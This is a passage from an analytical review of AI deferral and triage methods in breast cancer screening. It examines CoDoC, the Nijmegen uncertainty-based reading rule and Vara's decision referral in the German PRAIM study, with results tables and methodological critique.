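Conformal risk control also requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains. The share of cancers dismissed meets this condition because a higher threshold never dismisses fewer cancers, so the standard method can control sensitivity. It cannot control the cancer rate among dismissed exams, which is the quantity in TRUST's certificate, because that rate can also fall when a higher threshold adds mostly healthy women.

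Two later papers extend the method. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to use some of the permitted risk that the standard rule leaves unused. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) comes closest to TRUST because it builds risk control into training. It accounts for how a change in the network would move the threshold, while TRUST holds the threshold fixed during each pass. In its experiments, this worked better than applying risk control only after training. Shafie and colleagues did not compare TRUST with any conformal method, so it remains unclear whether their moving threshold has an advantage over these methods.

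## CoDoC: learning when to leave the decision to clinicians

TRUST uses the AI's scores and the true outcomes to choose which exams to dismiss. This choice doesn't depend on how well radiologists read the remaining exams, but handing over an exam helps only if the radiologists do better on it than the AI would.

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) uses past cases to compare the AI with clinicians at each level of the AI's score. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. When they replayed old UK screening exams, CoDoC gave fewer false alarms than double reading, found about as many cancers and left people a third of the reading. But the replay results depend on the assumption that readers would decide exactly as they did before, and a 2026 experiment with a version of Google's mammography AI casts doubt on that.

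### When the cost of deferring varies from case to case

Computer scientists call the general approach learning to defer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) explains it with a model that detects melanoma and is often wrong about tumours without pigment. The model should still decide those cases, even when it is uncertain, if the doctor is worse at spotting them. It should defer more cases of some other condition than its own uncertainty would suggest if the doctor knows that condition well.

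Their training objective adds up the loss of whoever makes each decision:

total loss = Σ [(1 − *s*) × loss(y, model's answer) + *s* × loss(y, clinician's answer)]

For each case, *s* is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it decides. Chow's rule uses a fixed penalty instead of the clinician's loss. Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives are equivalent if the clinician's loss is the same on every case, as it would be if the clinician never made mistakes.

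Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors count equally and deferring carries no penalty, the model should defer if the clinician is at least as likely to be right about the case as the model's own best answer. If the model is 90% sure and clinicians are right about 97% of similar cases, it should defer. If it is only 60% sure but clinicians are right about 55% of similar cases, it should decide. An uncertainty score would rank the second case ahead of the first for deferral.

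To train a network this way, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" as an extra class and use the loss

−log *P*(correct label) − [clinician was right] × log *P*(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 otherwise. When the clinician was wrong, the network can lower its loss only by learning the correct label. When the clinician was right, it can also do so by deferring.

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can work better than training them separately. In one example, a clinician is perfect on the larger of two patient groups, and the model can only draw a straight line between the classes. A line fitted to all patients separates the classes poorly in both groups. Joint training lets the system defer the larger group to the clinician and fit the line to the smaller group, where the clinician needs help.

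Hospitals can rarely do this, because they buy diagnostic AI as a finished product that regulators or the manufacturer do not let them change. CoDoC therefore leaves the classifier as it is and learns only when to use it and when to defer to a clinician.

### How CoDoC sets its deferral region

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe a simple procedure in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, the preprint of the *Nature Medicine* paper.

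1. Run the AI on a set of past exams, called the tuning set. For each exam, record the AI's score from 0 to 1, the clinicians' decision, and whether the woman turned out to have cancer.
2. Fix the score above which the AI, acting alone, would recall a woman.
3. Divide the exams into four groups: cancers that clinicians recalled, cancers they cleared, healthy women they recalled and healthy women they cleared. Estimate how the AI's scores are distributed in each group.
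4. Choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity, which leaves 1 − λ for specificity.
5. Calculate the "advantage" of deferring at each score, meaning how much the weighted sum of sensitivity and specificity would improve. Defer wherever it is positive.

If the AI and the clinicians agree, deferring changes nothing, so only disagreements count. At scores where the AI would clear the woman, the advantage is

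λ × (share of all cancers that have this score and that clinicians recalled) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women who have this score and whom clinicians recalled)

At scores where the AI would recall her, it is

(1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women who have this score and whom clinicians cleared) − λ × (share of all cancers that have this score and that clinicians cleared)

The distributions in step 3 are uncertain because cancers are scarce. A simpler method, threshold search, tries many pairs of cut-offs and keeps the pair that does best on the tuning set. With few cancers, many pairs tie for best. CoDoC instead replaces each exam with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps, a technique called kernel density estimation. The resulting curves cross zero at definite points, which become the edges of the deferral region. CoDoC uses a separate validation set to choose the width of the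 bumps.

CoDoC needs three values per exam and never uses an image. That makes it easy to add to a commercial product, but it also means that CoDoC handles two exams with the same score the same way, even if one shows a clear cluster of calcifications and the other a vague density that radiologists tend to misread. Mozannar and Sontag's network could in principle handle them differently, because its deferral rule uses the image.

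### An example with three score bands

Suppose an AI scores 100,000 exams, 600 of which show cancer, and would recall only the women whose scores fall in the top band. The table gives invented results for the AI and for clinicians who read every exam.

| AI score | Exams | Cancers | AI: missed cancers | AI: false recalls | Clinicians: missed cancers | Clinicians: false recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
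| Low | 80,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 1,600 |
| Middle | 19,500 | 260 | 260 | 0 | 80 | 1,500 |
| High | 500 | 300 | 0 | 200 | 15 | 120 |

If one missed cancer is as bad as 100 false recalls, as in the earlier example, the AI does better than clinicians in the low and high bands. In the low band, clinicians find 10 cancers that the AI misses, but they recall 160 healthy women for each one. In the high band, they spare 80 healthy women a recall but miss 15 cancers. Clinicians do better only in the middle band, where they find 180 extra cancers for 1,500 false recalls.

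Deferring only the middle band to clinicians results in 120 missed cancers and 1,700 false recalls. If clinicians read every exam, they would miss 125 cancers and make 3,220 false recalls, and they would have five times as many exams to read.

The benefit of deferring depends on the clinicians as much as on the AI. Even with the same AI scores and the same uncertainty about these exams, deferring would have no benefit if clinicians found 15 or fewer of the 260 cancers in the middle band and still recalled 1,500 healthy women. This is true even without counting the clinicians' time.

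The choice of λ determines how many false recalls count as much as one missed cancer. The relationship is not obvious because λ applies to percentages of two groups of very different sizes, exams with cancer and exams without. With 600 cancers per 100,000 exams, equal weights would make one missed cancer as bad as 166 false recalls, while a ratio of 100 to 1 corresponds to a λ of about 0.38. CoDoC can also include a penalty for each read, which would shrink the deferral region.

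### Results on UK and US exams

The UK test set was a random tenth of the women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. It included 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-proven cancer within 39 months, a period long enough to include the next screening round. The team fitted CoDoC on 12,169 other exams, which included 243 cancers, and used nearly 49,000 more to choose among the fitted versions.

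Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on two collections from the US, where one radiologist reads each exam. One came from a community screening site whose images were not used to train the AI. For the other, from New York University (NYU), they used a different group's AI. The table shows versions of CoDoC that favour either specificity or sensitivity.

| Test set | Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
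|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 414 cancers | Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| | First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| | AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| | CoDoC with double reading, for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| | CoDoC with double reading, for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| | CoDoC with first reader, for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| | CoDoC with first reader, for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| US community site, 174 cancers | Radiologist | 50.0% | 88.0% |
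| | AI alone | 48.3% | 86.3% |
| | CoDoC, for specificity | 50.0% | 91.2% |
| | CoDoC, for sensitivity | 56.9% | 87.5% |
| NYU, 30 cancers | Radiologist | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| | AI alone | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| | CoDoC, for specificity | 96.7% | 90.9% |

The best-known result compares UK double reading with the version of CoDoC that defers to double reading and favours specificity. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives at the same false-negative rate. It also cut workload by 66%, from 2.1 human reads per exam to 0.7, because the AI settled about two-thirds of the exams by itself.

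The 25% reduction in false recalls looks slightly too high. The specificities in the preprint imply a drop from about 990 to about 790, or 20%, which would still be a large gain. The reported fall in all recalls, from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, also fits a reduction of roughly a fifth in false recalls. The number of cancers found was nearly the same, at about 283 against 280, but they were not necessarily in the same women, because the AI may have cleared some whom the readers recalled, and vice versa.

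Some of the other comparisons rely on a generous definition of "no worse". The team counted a result as non-inferior if they could rule out a drop of more than 5 percentage points. Double reading falsely recalls 3.9% of healthy women, so a 5-point drop in specificity would more than double the number of false recalls. The version that favours sensitivity found about 14 more cancers than double reading but made about 250 more false recalls, an increase of a quarter. Its specificity still counted as non-inferior. Many programmes might accept that trade of 18 false recalls per extra cancer.

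The same problem affects the more ambitious claim that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading while using 15% of one reader's workload. Its specificity was 0.4 percentage points higher, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, or about 13 more missed cancers among 414.

The US results suggest that the method can adapt to a new site. At the community site, the team refitted only the deferral rule, using local exams that included 139 cancers. The version that favours sensitivity found 12 more cancers than the radiologists (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.4 to 13.2 percentage points). At NYU, false positives fell by about 40%, and both the radiologists and CoDoC found 29 of the 30 cancers. The number of human reads roughly halved at both sites.

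CoDoC improved three of five commercial tuberculosis screening programs when tested on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh, but not the two most accurate ones. To check whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two, the team allowed up to ten separate deferral regions and fitted them directly to the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, deferral barely improved either program. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

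### Few cancers in each band

Dvijotham and Cemgil write in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023) that CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred training examples. That may hold for tuberculosis clinics, where disease is common, but 300 consecutive breast screening exams would include about two cancers.

Even the UK tuning set, with 243 cancers, gives only rough estimates of readers' sensitivity within narrow score bands. Ten bands with equal numbers of cancers would have about 24 each. If readers had found 17 of the 24 in one band, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity there would run from 49% to 87%. The NYU tuning set had only 26 cancers, which would be fewer than three per band. Smoothing helps by using data from neighbouring scores. It outperformed threshold search at NYU, while the two methods gave nearly identical results on the larger UK set. But smoothing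 can also blur a real change in readers' accuracy, and it cannot show readers' sensitivity at scores where the tuning set has no cancers.

### Outcomes that depend on who was recalled

In the NYU data, a woman counted as having cancer only if a biopsy within 120 days found it. Women rarely have a biopsy soon after screening unless a radiologist has recalled them, which probably explains most of the radiologists' 96.7% sensitivity. If a radiologist cleared a woman whose cancer was found a year later, she would still count as healthy, so the radiologist would be scored as correct and an AI that had flagged her would be scored as raising a false alarm.

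Both errors make clinicians look better than they are, so CoDoC would tend to defer too often and underestimate the AI's ability to find cancers that readers miss. The 39 months of follow-up in the UK largely avoid this problem, which is one reason to trust the UK results more than those from NYU.

Researchers outside Google could test CoDoC on public data with long follow-up, such as CSAW-CC, a Swedish dataset with 873 cancers and 7,850 healthy controls. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) uses this dataset to study a related question. CSAW-CC includes the outcomes and clinicians' decisions that CoDoC needs, with the separate decisions of two radiologists for each exam, and any AI could supply the scores.

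### Old decisions standing in for new ones

The CoDoC study used clinicians' past decisions rather than new readings. When the system deferred an exam, the researchers looked up what clinicians had decided years earlier, when they were reading a full stream of exams without AI. In a working system, clinicians would mainly see the exams that the AI deferred, which could change how they read.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured how much new decisions by readers can matter in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They used version 1.2 of Google's mammography AI and exams from 50,000 women at two London centres, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions. The AI replaced the second reader. Where the centres' rules called for arbitration, pairs drawn from 22 readers reviewed the exam again and made a new decision.

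Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for the two original human readers. Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage, reducing the figures to 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbitrating pairs overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI: 13 for cancers found at that screening, 28 for interval cancers and 52 for cancers found at the next round. Arbitrations rose by 53%, although the team estimates that total reading time would still fall by 40%.

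CoDoC, by contrast, recalls women with high scores without asking a reader. No arbitrator could cancel those recalls, so CoDoC might keep more of the AI's early detections, but staff at the assessment clinic would still have to locate the cancer. Experts had marked the tumour's position in 84 of the overruled cases, and the AI had pointed to the wrong place in 36 of them. CoDoC's data include no locations, so any recall of a woman who had cancer counts as correct in its results, even if the AI reacted to something harmless elsewhere in the breast.

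*Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) draws more limited conclusions from a replay. It reports the errors among the cases the model keeps, including 46 missed cancers under one rule, but does not estimate accuracy after human review. That accuracy would depend on who reads the deferred cases, what further imaging they can order and how they settle disagreements.

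### Later versions and rivals

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, still presents CoDoC as a standard example of the approach. It also describes a system in which a language model hands over uncertain cases with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis, which CoDoC does not give the clinician.

CoDoC's closest successor is for liver disease. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) extended the advantage calculation from a yes-or-no diagnosis to five stages of liver scarring by turning the stages into four yes-or-no questions. They also let the classifier adapt to scans from new hospitals. Among 192 patients at the original hospital, the system deferred 36, and deferral gave the right stage or a closer one for 23 of them. On a version of the AUC for ordered stages, the combined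 system scored 0.92, the radiologists 0.91 and the AI 0.90. At a second hospital, the system and the radiologists both scored 0.87. Deferral did little harm in these small samples, but it improved only slightly on radiologists alone.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) question whether learning the deferral rule is worthwhile. Their paper, *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five uncertainty scores on 101,442 eye images, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. As the learned methods deferred more images, their accuracy on the rest rose and then fell, peaking at about 15% deferral for one method and 40% for the other. Tiny changes in the penalty setting greatly changed how many images were deferred, and one method learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it could classify them. Several uncertainty scores worked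 better, especially on images with added noise, though Monte Carlo dropout did worse the more it deferred.

These results justify caution about training a network to defer, but they provide little evidence about CoDoC's central idea. Both learned methods used a fixed penalty for deferral, as Chow's rule does, and the study measured accuracy only on the images that the AI kept. It had no clinicians' decisions, so it could not show whether clinicians would have done better than the AI on the deferred images.

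CoDoC also needs the AI's score to carry some information about its errors. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight open-weight models that handle both images and text could detect tumours on brain scans, and asked for a confidence level with each answer. For scans from patients with brain tumours, no confidence threshold kept any model's error rate at or below 5%. One model averaged 97% confidence in its "tumour" answers whether they were right or wrong. With a score like that, CoDoC could do little more than defer every "tumour" answer or none. In all eight models, the link between confidence and correctness also reversed between the patients and a group of healthy volunteers, so a deferral region fitted to one group could be wrong for the other.

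## The Nijmegen study: letting AI decide only when it is certain

CoDoC uses an AI's existing score. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, instead built a model that gives two numbers for each screening exam: the probability of malignancy and an estimate of how uncertain that probability is. When the uncertainty is low, the AI clears or recalls the woman by itself. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual. Their paper, *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, appeared in *Radiology* in August 2025.

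Applied to past Dutch screening data, this rule would have cut the number of exams radiologists read by 38%, with almost no change in recalls or cancers found. But the best uncertainty score was nearly the probability in another form, and radiologists also did worse on the exams the AI was unsure about.

### The exams and the model

According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the study used 41,469 exams of 15,522 women, taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The data included 332 screen-detected and 34 interval cancers, with no extra cancer cases added.

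The 332 cancers amount to 8.0 per 1,000 exams, but double reading found only 6.7 per 1,000. Follow-up lasted two years, so the 332 probably include cancers that radiologists missed at one visit and found at the next.

The model has a detector that marks suspicious regions and a network that estimates how likely each region is to be malignant. It combines the results into an exam score from 1 to 100. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance* gives its AUC as 0.92. At the same specificity as double reading (98.3%), the model found 61.6% of the cancers, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists. In a 2025 AJMC interview, *Uncertainty Metrics in AI-Assisted Mammograms Screenings*, Verboom said the team had accepted a weaker model so that they could experiment with uncertainty.

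### Eight uncertainty metrics and two thresholds

The team tried eight uncertainty metrics. The metrics differed in whether they used the spread of the network's answers over repeated dropout passes or the probability itself, and in whether they covered only the most suspicious region or every region the detector had marked. Only three of the eight let the AI decide some exams alone without worsening the overall results, according to *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the paper.

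The best metric was the entropy of the mean probability for the most suspicious region, much like the score that Chegini and Mahloojifar used for masses. Verboom told AJMC that the team had expected the metrics covering all regions to do better. One region may be enough because a recall usually depends on the worst-looking spot. A detector set to miss very little also marks many harmless spots, and measuring doubt about those does little to help decide whether to recall the woman. Entropy also has an advantage over the spread between dropout passes, because it stays high for an ambiguous region even when the passes agree.

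The rule needs one threshold for uncertainty and another for malignancy. The team split the data in half by patient and searched the first half for the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest exams to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading. They then applied that pair to the other half. They therefore judged each metric by how well the AI and the radiologists did together. Konuk, Welch and colleagues recommend the same kind of test in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*.

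### Three exams

Judging from the published examples, the cut-off for certainty is between 0.57 and 0.86 bits. With an illustrative cut-off of 0.7 bits, the rule treats three exams as follows. The first two are invented and the third is real.

- **Certain and normal.** The most suspicious region has a mean probability of 4%, which gives an entropy of 0.24 bits. The AI clears the woman, and no radiologist sees her images.
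- **Certain and suspicious.** The mean probability is 95% and the entropy 0.29 bits. The AI recalls the woman, again without a radiologist.
- **Uncertain.** A 67-year-old woman had an invasive cancer, but the AI scored her exam at 40 out of 100, too low for a recall. Its uncertainty was 0.86, so the rule sends the exam to double reading. Both radiologists had asked for more imaging when they read it at screening.

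With two classes, entropy depends only on the probability, so a cut-off of 0.7 bits means clearing exams below about 19%, recalling women above about 81% and deferring everything in between. This is close to the decision referral described earlier, except that with entropy the two limits must be equally far from 50%.

Clearing a woman with a real 19% chance of cancer would be indefensible, but the network's probabilities must be far too high, because the rule defers 62% of exams when fewer than 1% contain cancer. This inflation makes a symmetrical cut-off workable here. Correcting the probabilities for the true prevalence would bring the entropy of most exams close to zero, and the old cut-off would then let the AI dismiss many exams that it now defers. A programme that adopted this method would have to reset the cut-off after any such correction.

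### Results beside double reading

The team compared the rule with standard double reading and with two simpler uses of the same AI. In one, the AI decided every exam. In the other, the AI dismissed the exams with the lowest scores, regardless of uncertainty, and the rest went to double reading. The figures come from RSNA and *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*.

| Strategy | Exams that radiologists read | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
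|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI decides when certain | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |
| AI decides every exam | 0% | 52.8 | Similar to double reading |
| AI dismisses the lowest scores | 91.1% | Similar to double reading | Similar to double reading |

The test half contained about 20,700 exams, so the AI would have decided roughly 7,900. Almost all of those decisions were dismissals. It would have recalled about 93 women, 19% of all recalls. By a rough calculation, about 70% of them had cancer, compared with 28% of the women recalled under double reading.

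The AI would have dismissed only one of the cancers that radiologists had found. The woman was 52, and her mammogram showed calcifications from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts. The AI gave her exam a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain. The first radiologist had also called the breast normal and the second suspicious, and she was recalled only after arbitration.

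One such cancer in 20,700 exams is about 5 per 100,000 women screened, but the 95% confidence interval reaches 27 per 100,000. The count also leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Double reading found 88.9% of the cancers in the exams that the AI was certain about, so it missed eight or nine, and the AI probably dismissed most of them. Up to about ten of the 7,800 dismissed exams (0.13%) would therefore have had cancer. That rate is within the range of dismissal thresholds in the earlier cost example.

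The AI's AUC was 0.96 for the exams it was certain about and 0.87 for the others. Some of this gap results from the method itself, because setting aside exams with middling probabilities leaves mostly those with very low or very high ones, which any reasonably good score separates more easily.

The comparison with the fourth strategy is also less clear than it looks. A rule that only dismisses exams can never find a cancer that radiologists missed, so to match double reading it can't miss any cancer that the radiologists found. The team's rule can make up for a missed cancer by recalling a woman with cancer whom the radiologists had cleared. The gap between 91.1% and 61.9% may therefore depend on a few low-scoring cancers in the first half of the data. A fairer comparison would use two freely chosen thresholds on the score. RSNA's *AI as a Second Reader in Mammography* describes another study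 in which this approach cut the workload by 49.7%.

### Radiologists find the same exams difficult

Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that "radiologists also made more mistakes" on the exams that the AI was unsure about. In the published figures, double reading found 72.3% of all cancers and 88.9% of those in the certain group, which implies about 61% in the uncertain group. Some of the missed cancers may have been invisible at the time.

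Dense breasts were more common in the uncertain group, which probably explains part of the overlap. Verboom was surprised that the types of cancer did not differ between the groups. Tumour size did not differ either.

This overlap makes deferral less valuable, as CoDoC's advantage calculation implies. The uncertain group contained about 110 cancers, of which radiologists found about 67. A similar subtraction suggests that the AI alone would have found about 49 at a comparable specificity, although this mixes results from slightly different thresholds. Deferring those exams therefore found around 18 more cancers. If radiologists had been as good on uncertain exams as on certain ones, they would have found 98 cancers, 49 more than the AI alone.

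Deferral was still worthwhile, since the AI did even worse on these exams than the radiologists. But double reading missed about 43 cancers in the deferred exams, several times as many as were missed in the exams that the AI decided. Programmes might do more for these women by offering another kind of imaging, such as ultrasound or MRI, than by rereading the same mammogram. The Dutch rule would select too many women for this, because it marks 62% of all exams as uncertain. A programme would need a stricter cut-off, or one combined with breast density, and the study tested neither.

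### One unit, one manufacturer and no stopwatch

All the exams came from one screening unit that used one manufacturer's machines. The two halves of the data were therefore very similar, and the thresholds might work less well elsewhere. The oldest images date from 2003, and none used tomosynthesis. Verboom told AJMC that the method should work in other countries but the numbers would change, particularly where a single radiologist reads each exam.

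The uncertainty score also covers only the second stage of the model. If the detector fails to mark a tumour, the network classifies only the harmless regions around it. It may well do so with high certainty, which makes the exam look safe to dismiss. The team left out the detector's uncertainty because the detector misses few lesions, but the score gives no warning when it does miss one.

The team also did not measure reading time. Radiologists would read 38% fewer exams, but the exams they skip are probably quicker to read. If an exam that the AI is certain about takes half as long to read as an uncertain one, radiologists would save only about 24% of their reading time.

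As with CoDoC, the results are based on radiologists' past decisions. Under the new rule, the share of exams with cancer would hardly change for radiologists, because the rate is similar in the uncertain exams they would read (8.6 per 1,000) and the certain ones (9.8 per 1,000). Risk triage, by contrast, deliberately concentrates cancers in one group. But the AI would handle many of the obvious cancers, so only about 18% of the women whom radiologists recalled would have cancer. Radiologists might become more hesitant to recall women, or they might get used to the lower rate.

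Allegretto reports that the team is planning a prospective study. In 2025 the Dutch programme was not using AI, which Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists* attributes partly to computer systems that were not ready for it.

### What women accept

Most women surveyed want a radiologist involved. *Are women ready for AI to read their mammograms?* (Ridley) reports that over 75% of about 900 Dutch women disapproved of AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23 of 518 women in the United States (4.4%) would accept AI alone, while 71% wanted it as a second reader. Only 15% of the women invited to the US survey took part.

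In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a survey of 1,534 people at a clinic for breast symptoms, 66.1% preferred a radiologist even if AI proved more accurate. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* cites strong support for fully autonomous AI in a Swedish study, but lower support in Britain, the Netherlands and Italy.

These surveys are mostly about AI reading every exam, whereas under the Dutch rule it decides roughly four in ten. The closest match to that rule is in an Australian experiment by Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. They asked 802 people to choose repeatedly between hypothetical screening programmes. In one version, specialists read only the exams that AI did not class as very low risk. Participants would accept this version only if their results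 came 21 days sooner than under current practice, which no programme could offer because the current wait is 14 days.

The average combines sharply different views. About 40% of participants cared mainly about accuracy and had no clear objection to AI dismissing exams, while the other 60% objected, some very strongly. Pearce and colleagues estimate that introducing AI against women's wishes could cut participation by up to 22%, but that figure compares AI at its present accuracy with AI that outperforms every radiologist. They did not estimate how letting AI dismiss exams would affect participation.

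Verboom and colleagues suggest a compromise, quoted in AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*. The AI would decide alone only when it is certain that an exam is normal, and radiologists would read all the others, including those that the AI would recall. This would add very little work, about 93 exams on top of the 12,800 or so that radiologists already read in the test half. It would also give many women the check they want. In the survey by Ozcan and colleagues, 88.9% of the women who answered the question wanted a radiologist to check an abnormal AI result before they booked further tests. In the AJMC interview, Verboom argues for the compromise on the grounds that a radiologist can explain to a woman why she has been recalled.

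Radiologists may wrongly cancel some of these recalls, as the arbitrators did in the London experiment by Warren and colleagues. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, investigators in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial thought that radiologists might underrate exams flagged by AI, or that the signs of cancer in them might be harder for a person to see. If seven in ten of the AI's confident recalls are cancers, a programme could let radiologists add an explanation to a recall but require a strong reason to cancel it.

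The compromise would not change the dismissals, which most of the Australian participants objected to. For every woman the AI would recall on its own, it would send about 84 others a letter reporting a normal result without anyone having looked at their images.

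## Vara in Germany: from decision referral to a national screening programme

Verboom and colleagues tested their rule only on past exams, but Vara, a Berlin company, has used a similar design in live screening. Its software ran at 12 sites of the German programme during PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues. The AI classed more than half of the exams as normal, and radiologists still read all of them. Their readings show how many cancers detectable by radiologists would have been missed if those exams had gone unread.

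### Two thresholds, set separately

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested decision referral on past German exams. In this design, described earlier, a radiologist reads only the exams that the AI scores between a lower and an upper threshold. The design has no separate uncertainty score, so the AI counts as confident whenever its score falls outside that range.

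Leibig and colleagues used a set of validation exams to choose two thresholds separately, each based on its own kind of error, whereas the Dutch team's entropy cut-off fixed both at once. In their main version, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of healthy exams scored below the upper one.

They then tested the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two sites that had supplied no training data, weighting the exams to match the mix in ordinary screening. They compared its decisions with those a single radiologist had made at the time, before any consensus conference. A false alarm in the table therefore means sending an exam to the conference, which is much less serious than a recall.

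| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal exams that the AI clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main version | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, set to clear the most exams | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, set to find the most cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the AI and radiologist together were better than either alone. The AI's errors were concentrated in the middle of its range of scores, where the radiologist took over. Sensitivity rose by 4.4 percentage points for calcifications and by 1.9 for masses.

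But the test included only cancers that screening had detected, so double reading had a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and the AI could not have found a cancer that both original readers had missed. The gain came from cancers that one reader missed and the other caught. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI output. Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

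### What radiologists saw during PRAIM

Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists could read each exam either in Vara's viewer, with AI support, or in their usual software. The AI scored every exam and treated it in one of three ways.

- It tagged 56.7% of exams "normal". Radiologists could see the tag in Vara's worklist before they opened the exam.
- It marked about 1.5% as highly suspicious, which armed a "safety net". The radiologist first read the exam without any hint from the AI. If the radiologist called it normal, the viewer raised an alert, pointed to the suspicious spot and asked for a second look.
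- It gave no opinion on the remaining 42% or so.

The AI thus abstained on exams with intermediate scores, as in decision referral, but it could not decide the exams at either extreme on its own. Two radiologists still read each one, and they could disregard the tag or reject the alert. Showing the alert only after the first reading keeps that reading independent and spares radiologists from looking at AI marks on exams they already find suspicious.

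Vara used separate models for the two tasks, one tuned to miss few cancers and the other to raise few false alarms. It updated the models three times during PRAIM, so the study evaluated a changing product.

An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its readers filed the report from Vara's viewer. For 152,970 of the 260,739 women in that group, only one reader did so, and the other saw no AI results. The control group contained the remaining 201,079 women.

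### More cancers, and no more recalls after adjustment

Eisemann and colleagues report both raw rates and rates adjusted for differences between the groups. The raw conference rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group, raw | Control, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conferences | 124.0 | 109.4 | 112.7 | 111.1 |
| Recalls | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
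| Biopsies | 10.9 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

After adjustment, radiologists with AI support found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and their recall rate was 2.5% lower (interval 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher). Before adjustment, the gain in cancers was smaller and recalls were 16% higher with AI. The finding that AI support detected more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the adjustment.

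The groups needed adjusting because radiologists chose the viewer exam by exam, and the tag influenced their choice. Some read all the exams tagged normal in Vara's viewer, where a tab presented them one after another, and then read the rest in their usual software. They switched because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at the same time until partway through the study, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had annotated the images in the same program. As a result, 59.4% of exams in the AI group had the normal tag, compared with 53.3% of the controls, and more of the cancers ended up among the controls.

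The team learned of this habit while still collecting data and replaced its original analysis. The new analysis first estimates a propensity score for each exam, the probability that the exam's readers would use Vara's viewer for an exam with that tag. It then weights each AI exam by 1 minus the score and each control exam by the score.

Suppose two radiologists read 100 tagged exams, 90 of them with AI, and 100 untagged exams, 40 of them with AI. Tagged exams make up 69% of the AI exams but only 14% of the controls, which were read without AI. After weighting, the 90 tagged AI exams count as 9 (90 × 0.1), and so do the 10 tagged controls (10 × 0.9). The untagged exams count as 24 in each group (40 × 0.6 and 60 × 0.4), so both groups now have the same mix of tagged and untagged exams. Readers who always or never used the viewer get a weight of zero because they offer no comparison between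 reading with and without it.

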